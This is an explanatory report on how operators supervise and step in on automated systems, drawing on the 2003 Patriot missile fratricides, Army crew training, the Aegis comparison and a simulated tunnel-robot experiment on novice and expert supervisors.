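# Operator familiarity and joint training for intervening in autonomous systems

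## What an operator must know in order to step in

In supervisory control, a machine runs a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Modern airliners, cars with driver assistance and air defence batteries all work this way at least part of the time. *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), traces the idea to spaceflight. Radio delays of minutes or hours kept controllers on the ground from steering distant spacecraft directly, so the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed moving part of the control on board. The supervisor has less to do from moment to moment, but does not necessarily need to know less.

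The Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. When its radar detects an object and the computer classifies it as a hostile missile, the classification appears on the operator's screen. What the operator must do next depends on the battery's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds its fire until the operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement, though the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The operator may have only seconds to decide. Stopping the shot may let a real missile through, but doing nothing when the classification is wrong may destroy a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did twice in Iraq in 2003.

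### The steps of an intervention

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, overrides, redirects or takes over from the machine, or withholds consent. Before intervening, the operator has to notice that something is off, diagnose it, predict what the machine will do if left alone, and choose what to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the process slightly differently, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Noticing, diagnosing and predicting also match the usual definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future.

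Each step requires different knowledge. To notice a problem, the operator needs a cue on the display and must know where to look and how the system normally behaves. To diagnose a doubtful label, the Patriot operator needs to know how real missiles and aircraft move and which mistakes the computer tends to make. Predicting what happens next depends almost entirely on knowing the machine, including which mode it is in, how long it will wait and whether it tends to correct itself. Choosing what to do requires knowing the rules of engagement and the consequences of being wrong either way. Acting requires knowing which control does what and whether it still works at this point in the sequence. Acting is hard in Patriot's automatic mode because there are few points at which an operator can influence the engagement.

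An operator needs more than attention to step in. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with cars whose automation was highly reliable but needed supervision. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and exposed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. The researchers interpret these crashes as failures of prediction, in which drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act.

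People who have been watching a task instead of doing it detect problems more slowly and respond less effectively. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, credit Endsley and a colleague with first formalising the concept in 1995, but experiments with pilots had suggested the same problem since the 1970s. Merat and colleagues distinguish losing physical control from losing attention. A driver who has given up the wheel but still monitors the road is "on the loop", and only a driver who has stopped monitoring is out of it. Monitoring the road does not remove the delay. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers who supervised automated steering and speed control made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove themselves, and with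 less time left before a collision.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's outputs or actions without adequate checking. Even diligent people can develop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can lose the habit of checking.

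### Task, automation and system

Three kinds of knowledge are easily confused here. Task knowledge is what the operator would need even if nothing were automated, such as how missiles fly, whose aircraft are in the area, and what the rules permit. General knowledge of automation covers patterns common to automated systems, such as software handling unusual cases badly and people over-trusting whatever usually works. System familiarity is working knowledge of how one particular system behaves, including its typical failures. Discussions of who should oversee AI often make only a coarser distinction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for instance, distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. This leaves open whether the oversight experts have studied AI failures in general or those of the particular system they oversee.

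To tell a fault from a harmless quirk, an operator must know how the particular machine usually behaves. Suppose a track on the Patriot screen vanishes and comes back with a different label. An expert on missiles knows that real missiles do not do that, and an expert on automation knows that displays sometimes go wrong. From that knowledge alone, neither can tell whether this radar does it every day without harm or has just begun to fail.

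In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. When the robot got stuck against a wall, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping, reasoning that the robot sometimes frees itself in that time. Expertise in tunnels would not have taught the participant how long to wait. The participant was also new to the simulator, so the rule must have come from very little experience and may have been wrong.

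A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system works, used to predict what it will do next. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) describes it as normally grounded in fact, for example through training, and then growing with use, when the operator can add unproven and perhaps false beliefs. For any complex system, the model is also incomplete, because the system has too many possible behaviours across all conditions for anyone to know them all. Operators therefore cannot be expected to understand the system fully, but their model should be right about the situations where they might need to intervene.

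Some of the better evidence that this picture affects performance comes from cars. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), 78 licensed drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, in a simulator. All of them learned how to switch it on and adjust it. Half also received detailed information on how it works and where it fails, and they scored 93% on a test of their understanding, against 66% for the rest. During the drive, the system did not respond to three situations: a work zone, a slow motorcycle and a vehicle offset in its lane. Among drivers who switched the system off, the better-informed did so faster in all three cases, and the others came much closer to the obstacle. Whether drivers switched it off at all differed between the groups only for the motorcycle.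 The researchers assigned drivers to groups by their answers to a screening questionnaire about earlier experience, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand.

This finding is compatible with the test-track result, where explicit instructions on the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The simulator study found that better-informed drivers had an advantage over worse-informed ones, but it did not show that information prevents every failure. It also seems likely that half an hour of smooth driving weakens the effect of a warning given beforehand. Drivers may learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. A later experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), exposed drivers to different numbers and types of unusual events over four simulator sessions. As ITS Digest's *Exposure to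 Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports, those who had met rare events beyond the system's capability understood it better than those who had met only routine ones, so hours of trouble-free use are a poor measure of familiarity.

### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can fail to step in when the machine is wrong, or step in when the machine would have done better alone. The second error is easy to forget because a needless intervention often does no visible damage, whereas the first is described vividly in accident reports. In one of the four tunnels that Jiang and colleagues used, the robot explored more ground alone than with human help. Hawley warns that air defence crews who under-trust the automation during an attack by many missiles at once may deny it the latitude it needs.

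Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes two kinds of error. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies it to weapons, where the errors are engaging when no target is present and holding fire when one is. The theory also fits an operator supervising a machine, where the errors are stepping in when the machine is right and failing to step in when it is wrong. Each case presents some evidence that the machine is wrong. Faulty cases tend to present more than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in units of their spread. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the operator steps in.

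In a hypothetical example with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, an operator with a d′ of 1 who sets the criterion midway between the averages catches 69% of faults and interrupts 31% of sound operations. When urged to be more alert, this operator lowers the criterion and catches 84% of faults, but interrupts half of all sound operations. An operator with a d′ of 2 and a midway criterion catches the same 84% and interrupts only 16%. Urging alertness can move the criterion, but raising d′ requires the operator to get better at telling faults from sound operations.

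The best place for the criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each error costs. If p is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, and correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should step in once the evidence is at least β* times as probable under a fault as under normal working, where

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless intervention / cost of a missed fault).

If one case in a hundred is a fault, and a missed fault is as harmful as a needless intervention, β* is 99, so the operator should wait for very strong evidence. If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful, β* falls to 1. But at that setting even the operator with a d′ of 2 would be right in only about one intervention in twenty, because sound cases are so much more common. The operator of a more reliable machine therefore needs finer discrimination but has fewer faults to learn from.

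Expertise in the task does not determine where an operator sets the criterion for stepping in. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of AI decision support, found that the design of the interaction can shift people's evidence threshold, even when they are domain experts. Not every gain from training reflects better discrimination, either. In the cruise-control study, the system responded to one hazard, a slow vehicle ahead, by starting to brake, yet the better-informed drivers were more likely to switch it off in this case too. They may have been prudent, but the same pattern would appear if the lesson had only made them more ready to take over.

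Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. It is the practical counterpart of good discrimination, which is different from simply trusting the machine more or less. Hawley and colleagues pass on the advice of the researchers John Lee and Katrina See that training should cover how reliable the system is expected to be, what causes its lapses, and how the circumstances of use affect them, all of which is knowledge of a particular system.

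### More than a person at a console

An operator could have all this knowledge and still be unable to intervene responsibly. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. A stop button that does nothing gives the operator no power over the outcome, and a working one may not either if it is available only for a split second. A job so dull that a normal person's mind must wander undermines self-control. Gaube and colleagues warn that where these conditions are missing, an organisation can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

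Familiarity most directly affects the knowledge condition, but it also affects power, because operators can make little use of a control if they do not know what it will do in the current mode. In Hawley's experience, officials counted a "warm body" at the control station as human control, but an automated system with an inadequately trained crew was in practice fully automated. Those who call for meaningful human control over weapons therefore have to consider the crew's training as well as its presence.

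How much familiarity an operator needs depends on the system. A driver can learn the limits of cruise control in an afternoon, but a missile crew faces a far more complex machine, and the failures that matter may never have occurred in training. Logged hours and certificates do not directly show whether an operator can tell a fault from normal behaviour.

What someone learns on one system can help or harm their performance on another, an effect called transfer of training. Negative transfer occurs when a habit that was right on the old system is wrong on the new one. Even a change of mode can cause it. An operator used to Patriot's semi-automatic mode has learned that the battery holds fire if they do nothing, but in automatic mode it can fire unless they intervene.

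In joint training, operators practise with the actual autonomous system as one team, and in some forms the system also adapts to them. Operators might then see its odd behaviour before it matters in real use, but they might equally learn to work smoothly with a system whose worst failures never came up in practice.

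## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units, including these two. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts 12 engagements and three incidents by adding a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties.

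Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the war, his team studied both what went wrong in Iraq and what the crews had learned about their system before they went, so the case is directly relevant to how well operators need to know a system.

### What the crew could do in each mode

A crew of three in a single van controls a Patriot battery in combat. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe the roles in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, decides whether to fire. An assistant switches the launchers from standby to operate and presses the engage switch, and a third soldier handles communications. A tactical director at battalion level coordinates several batteries.

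A crew that is unsure can wait in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless the crew intervenes. The crew can stop an individual engagement or keep the launchers in standby, which blocks all shots, including justified ones. In automatic mode, it mostly lacks a way to let the computer handle clear cases while holding fire on doubtful ones.

Hawley traces this all-or-nothing design to Safeguard, a US anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s whose firing logic Patriot's engineers adapted. Safeguard was designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where planners would tolerate great risk. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

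That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step themselves. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but there were no shootdowns, and the Army came away confident. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

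### The two shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The battery fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew members.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, while the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, put it at about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The battery's mode is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but they do not say which incidents. Since the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode, the crew that shot down the Tornado may well have confirmed the engagement.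 If so, requiring human consent did not prevent the mistake.

After the Tornado shootdown, units put their launchers in standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing. The battery could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks". The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor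 neared its target, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead of a missile. The pilot was killed. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

The tactical director was paying attention but, in Hawley's reading, either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Expertise in missiles or a general suspicion of computers would not have prevented this mistake. The director needed to know that, in this configuration, standby was the only thing preventing a launch. The configuration was little more than a week old, so nobody can have had much practice with it. Crews ordinarily make a launcher ready before the decision to fire, but here making it ready was enough to launch a missile. The order to make the launchers ready looks like negative transfer, although no one has tested whether an old habit caused it.

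An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The Air Force, which controls Patriot's fire in a joint campaign, responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to shoot, even in self-defence. That effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

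### What the investigators found about training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at the base and watching crews train.

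The team's explanation began with the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the remaining work to the crew without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, and the developers did not fully correct these faults. Worse for the crews, the Army knew about the faults but did not cover them in operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Crews therefore lacked basic familiarity with the system and could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

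The prevailing culture made it harder for crews to discover the faults. After its apparent success against the Scuds, the branch had come to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, and a crew counted as ready if it executed the routine correctly. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the van and at battalion level. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced training and crew experience after 1991. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

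This account is persuasive, but it comes from a retrospective case study. The full inquiry reports are classified, and nobody tested whether better-trained crews would have held fire when shown the same tracks. Hawley had also warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The warning came before the accidents, which counts in its favour, but it also means that Hawley already had a thesis when the investigation began.

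More evidence came from a 2006 Army test of new Patriot software, which was supposed to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare and found that it was completing its training events without meeting the performance objectives. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that operating the software required more skill than the current training standard provided. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had separately recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The 2006 test showed that new software alone had not solved the problem, but it did not include a well-trained unit for comparison, so it cannot show how much improved training would have helped.

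### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and Mares (2007) argue in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the crews lacked adaptive expertise, the ability to handle situations that no drill covered. Army training, in their view, largely stopped at routine expertise, the ability to perform reliably when a situation contains little ambiguity. They treat routine expertise as the foundation for adaptive expertise, because a crew still struggling with the switches cannot also work out why a track looks odd.

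Their argument rests on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experts decide under time pressure. According to Klein, experts recognise a pattern from experience, recall an action that goes with it, and use their mental model of the system to check whether the action would work. The textbook method, by contrast, is to list the options, score each against a set of criteria and choose the best. Klein's "recognition-primed decision making" is fast, but it depends on what the person has seen. A crew that has practised only with tracks that the computer classified correctly has learned only one response to a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile, which is to launch.

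Certification did not test for this. Experts the team interviewed described Table VIII, the entry-level standard for Patriot crews, as a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. This is a rule of thumb that was not derived from Patriot crews. The initial course for enlisted operators lasts 20 weeks, and 11 of the 20 soldiers in a sample studied by Graves and colleagues had been in their current assignment for six months or less. Practising 40 hours a week throughout the course and six months in a unit would total about 1,800 hours, far short of Norman's estimate. Many operators have more experience than this, but not all time in a unit is supervised practice.

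Hawley and Mares recommended training scenarios that require judgment, with an expert on hand to explain what the crew got wrong and why. They warned that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and begin to game it. Adding the events of 2003 to the curriculum would not be enough, because they belong to a wider class of anomalies and the next one may look quite different. Operators must learn that the computer is usually but not always right, which is harder to teach than either obeying it or distrusting it.

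### What changed and what did not

Hawley considers the Army's most important change to be its acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command that decides on engagements and revised training to include incidents like those in Iraq. The revised training taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

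Engineers also added a control called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, the crew must explicitly consent to each engagement. Units had been leaving launchers in standby for the same purpose, but this turned "ready" into an order to fire. Weapon Safe is probably a better remedy than training for the error that destroyed the F/A-18, because it does not depend on anyone remembering the mode in a crisis. But Hawley's team found that such design changes altered how crews used the system, which created new training needs.

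The team also worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a different way of teaching. They used stand-alone simulators, new instructional modules and experienced soldiers as instructors. Crew members from an operational unit practised repeatedly and received feedback. The results were positive, and units could then acquire the additional equipment. The team considered the teaching method more important, but it received little follow-up.

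According to Hawley, training was not substantially longer by 2017, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when something unexpected happened.

Graves and colleagues observed Patriot training in the middle of the decade, and their account of the best of it is somewhat more encouraging. Before deploying overseas, battalions went through a certification with three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Evaluators introduced unexpected events, sometimes in response to what they heard the crews say on the radio, and reviewed each battle afterwards. Everyday training in the batteries was much less consistent. The soldiers who ran it did so in addition to their main job, and many had little preparation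 for teaching.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues designed the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a desktop program, to give new crew members some of the judgment that experts acquire over a career. It has five modules of increasing difficulty. The user sees a series of still images of a radar screen, with aircraft and missiles moving between frames, and must decide what to do and which facts mattered. The early modules explain the experts' reasoning after each decision, while the later ones give less feedback and let the user discover a bad decision through its consequences.

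These problems have no single correct answer, so the program compares the user with a panel of senior Patriot experts. Where the user has to put options in order of priority, the score is

D = Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²,

where uᵢ is the rank that the user gives to option i and eᵢ is the rank that the experts gave it. A score of zero means complete agreement. The program labels an answer "similar" to the experts' if D is less than a fifth of its worst possible value. The score measures agreement, which is not quite the same as being right. Some soldiers disputed the experts' reasoning, and one pointed out that his or her battery's own procedures called for a different response.

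The researchers tried the program on 20 soldiers from one brigade in a single session. Training took an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Sixteen of the soldiers were enlisted operators and four were warrant officers. None were lieutenants, although a lieutenant often makes the firing decision. Average scores fell from 76% in the first module to 42% in the fourth and 48% in the fifth. The modules also became harder, so the scores don't show whether anyone improved.

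The evidence of improvement comes from the soldiers' own ratings. After the session, they rated their understanding and skill in 11 areas from 0 to 7, both as they had been before the training and as they were now. Eighteen soldiers supplied complete ratings. All 11 averages rose, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The average for setting work and task priorities, for example, rose from 3.9 to 4.9. The average for countering the wrong classification of a track, the central problem in both shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which was not statistically significant.

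These numbers are weak evidence. The soldiers gave both ratings after the session, so the "before" figure is a recollection that the session may have influenced. Someone who has just spent a morning on a course also has some reason to feel that it helped. The study had no comparison group that spent the two hours on something else. The researchers made 11 comparisons, and under the strictest common correction, each would need a p-value below about 0.0045 to count as significant, but the lowest they report is 0.009. More fundamentally, people are poor judges of skills they lack. Hawley made this point about Patriot's operational tests, where operators new to a function often "don't know what they don't know". Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the soldiers' performance on the job improved.

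Even a proven gain from the program would only partly address what went wrong in 2003. Its designers left out the real system's sensitive capabilities, partly because they are classified and partly so that soldiers would concentrate on the air battle. Soldiers therefore practice judgment about the task but don't learn how Patriot's own radar and software tend to fail.

Patriot soldiers seem to think this second kind of knowledge matters most. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second to last, at 3.0. The crews may still have had automation bias, since people who trust a machine too much may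 not notice that they do. Warrant officers, who have especially deep technical training, worried more about automation bias than the others, although the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Aegis, the air defence system on many US Navy ships, has much the same range of modes as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to argue that organisations can build automation bias into the way they use a machine. The Army favoured the automatic mode and trained crews to trust it. By their account, the Navy relied more on people. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify a radar track and warned trainees that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction.

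Relying more on people than on automation did not prevent a disaster in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. They had about four minutes between its first appearance on radar and the decision to fire, considerably more than either estimate for the Tornado.

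The comparison shows that two services can use similar technology in very different ways, but not which way is safer, because a handful of shootdowns in different wars does not provide an error rate for either. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on faulty identification equipment dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster. The crew's mistake may also have had less to do with distrust of the machine than with its display. Ding reports that the screen did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so sailors had to compare readings and calculate it themselves during combat. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully for including such an indicator.

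The Navy spent more than a decade studying what to change. According to Hawley and Mares's summary of the results, marginally skilled operators cannot build the situation awareness they need, however good their equipment, and crews should practise adaptive decision making as teams. The recommendations for Patriot were similar, although the errors were opposite, since the Aegis crew disbelieved correct data and the Patriot crews acted on false classifications. The similarity would make sense if the underlying problem was that operators were poor at telling correct information from incorrect information, which trusting Aegis more or Patriot less would not have fixed.

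The Army later borrowed from the Navy's arrangement as well. During the 2006 test, it tried a fire coordination centre that Hawley likens to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, on the reasoning that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

### The case that the software was at fault

Ding argues that explanations centred on the crew leave out earlier problems in how the software was developed. Much military software follows a waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users try it out near the end. By then, the basic design is too expensive to change, so the system goes into service with known hazards that operators have to cope with. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, worked this way under a software modernisation contract it received in 1985.

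The strongest evidence for this view is that the hazard was already known. Patriot had had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and pilots were afraid to fly near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

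This objection is strong for the Tornado. If the crew had less than 10 seconds, even an expert who knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft as anti-radiation missiles could have done little to check. With a minute, that knowledge might have led the crew to hesitate or query the track. Hesitating would also have been risky, however, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar. The public evidence does not show whether a well-trained crew would have held fire.

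The F/A-18 case differs because the false track came from the radars, and crew training would not have removed it. But the batteries could not fire until someone ordered the launchers to ready, and a tactical director who understood the mode well would have known that this order would allow them to fire. The director might still have chosen to engage what looked like an incoming missile, but would have done so deliberately.

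The two explanations overlap. Hawley traces the crews' failures to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and Ding relies on his work for much of the Patriot case. Involving operators early would probably have led to a better machine, and it might also have produced people who knew its weaknesses and could teach them to others. If Ding is right, though, training is no substitute for repair. Once testers have found that a system mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles, its owners should fix the fault as well as warn the crew.

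### Can training produce a reliable supervisor?

By 2017, after more than 35 years of work on air defence, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. People are very poor at staying alert for long periods in which nothing happens, and at maintaining the broad awareness they would need to intervene well. He concluded that expecting reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, unreasonable. Simulators do not fully solve the problem, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are also the hardest to reproduce in training.

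Hawley's doubt is best founded when it comes to vigilance, since knowing more about Patriot will not keep a soldier alert after many quiet hours. But neither shootdown is known to have been caused by inattention. Public accounts describe a crew that acted on a wrong label and a director who misjudged the effect of an order, and both errors involve knowledge that people can acquire. Hawley's pessimism rests on long observation of crews who mostly did not get the training he recommended. By his own account, the Army never adopted the ambitious kind of training beyond a demonstration, so it is hard to call it a failure.

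Hawley still calls for training with "tough cases" that stretch trainees' understanding, and for crews to build trust gradually as they learn from experience when the system can be trusted. Laboratory studies also bear on the value of experience, and they allow comparisons that the Patriot record does not.

### From programmed rules to machine learning

The versions of Patriot and Aegis discussed here run on rules that programmers wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, argued in 2026 that this limits how far lessons from these systems apply to newer weapons. Engineers can in principle trace why rule-based software produced a particular output. A machine-learning system learns its rules from training data, and even its designers may be unable to explain how it reaches a result. Its accuracy can fall quickly and without warning outside the conditions it was trained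 on, while its outputs look just as confident.

If that is right, operators will find it harder to become familiar with a system, and their knowledge will go out of date sooner. Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles was a specific fault that an instructor could have described in an afternoon. Any list of a learned system's faults is likely to be incomplete, and it may be valid only for one place. ARI gives the example of an image-recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly on pictures of Germany or Russia. A crew that knew such a system well in one theatre could remain just as confident in the next, where the same software would make different errors.

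This contrast should not be overstated, however. Engineers' ability to trace a failure afterwards does little to help a crew anticipate it. The ghost tracks arose when several radars operated close together, and they were no easier for the tactical director to recognise just because people had written Patriot's rules. Patriot's behaviour also changed with each software upgrade, so its crews already had to relearn parts of the system.

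Requiring a minimum decision time looks doubtful as a remedy for both kinds of machine. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for time-critical defences. If the British inquiry was right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Extra time is useful to operators who have some way to check the machine and know when to use it. To know when to check a learned system, crews may need to watch it fail in the conditions where they will use it, and to do so again after each significant update.

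## Experiments on novice and experienced supervisors

With machines simpler than Patriot, experimenters can show every supervisor an identical fault and record who steps in, when, and whether it helps.

### One robot and four tunnels

Jiang and colleagues recruited 27 staff and doctoral students from their own institutions, Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They classed 11 participants as novices, with little or no background in AI, robotics or similar simulations. Another 11 were intermediates, who knew something about AI and robotics but were new to this simulator. The remaining five were experienced and had used the simulator for one to five years.

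Each participant watched a tracked robot explore four tunnels. The screen showed a growing map, the robot's planned path and the view from its cameras. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. To intervene, a participant placed a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Each person could do this once per tunnel, and the simulation stopped as soon as they did.

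The designers built a failure into every tunnel, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. They defined a well-timed intervention as one made when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, and measured how much earlier or later each person acted. They also recorded each waypoint's position and the direction it pointed the robot. To test whether the intervention helped, they continued the simulation from the waypoint and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored when left alone.

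Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who tended to wait until the robot was close to the built-in failure. Experienced participants placed their waypoints consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, and in the first tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage. After a novice's help, the robot did not explore significantly more than it did alone (p = 0.13), and some novices made it do worse. The experienced group achieved the highest coverage in three of the four tunnels.

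In the other tunnel, the robot did better alone. It never got obviously stuck, but late in the run it turned into a long tunnel it had already covered instead of a short one it had not. Only a few participants recognised the mistake. Many of the others had probably used their one intervention on a hesitation that the robot would have resolved by itself.

Nineteen people also rated their confidence in their interventions out of ten. Novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. The novices' confidence is understandable because the simulation stopped at the waypoint, so nobody saw the results of their interventions. Intermediates may have known enough to imagine how their interventions could go wrong.

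Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to give it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate operators' expertise from their behaviour and adapt to it, which might be easier than training everyone to expert level. But a robot can ask for help only when it detects a problem, so one that takes the wrong tunnel with high confidence in its route presumably would not ask.

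### How much the tunnel results can support

Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced participants, although they included everyone they could find. They formed the groups after the experiment, using participants' own accounts of their background. They counted participants as experienced if they had either used the simulator for a long time or had substantial experience in AI and robotics, so the group mixes familiarity with the system and general skill.

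The intermediates had general knowledge of robots but no familiarity with this one. They were about as patient as the experienced group, but their waypoints often went wrong in the same way as the novices'. Perhaps general knowledge is enough for people to learn to wait, but they need experience with a particular robot to know what help it can use. The study was too small to establish this.

Early intervention is also not necessarily an error. The ten-second reference came from the scenario designers, and experienced users of the same laboratory's simulator may have shared the designers' sense of how long to wait. Supervisors could also intervene only once per tunnel, so a novice who reacted to a harmless pause could not help again when the real failure came. In the field, the same novice might lose a few seconds and be able to intervene again.

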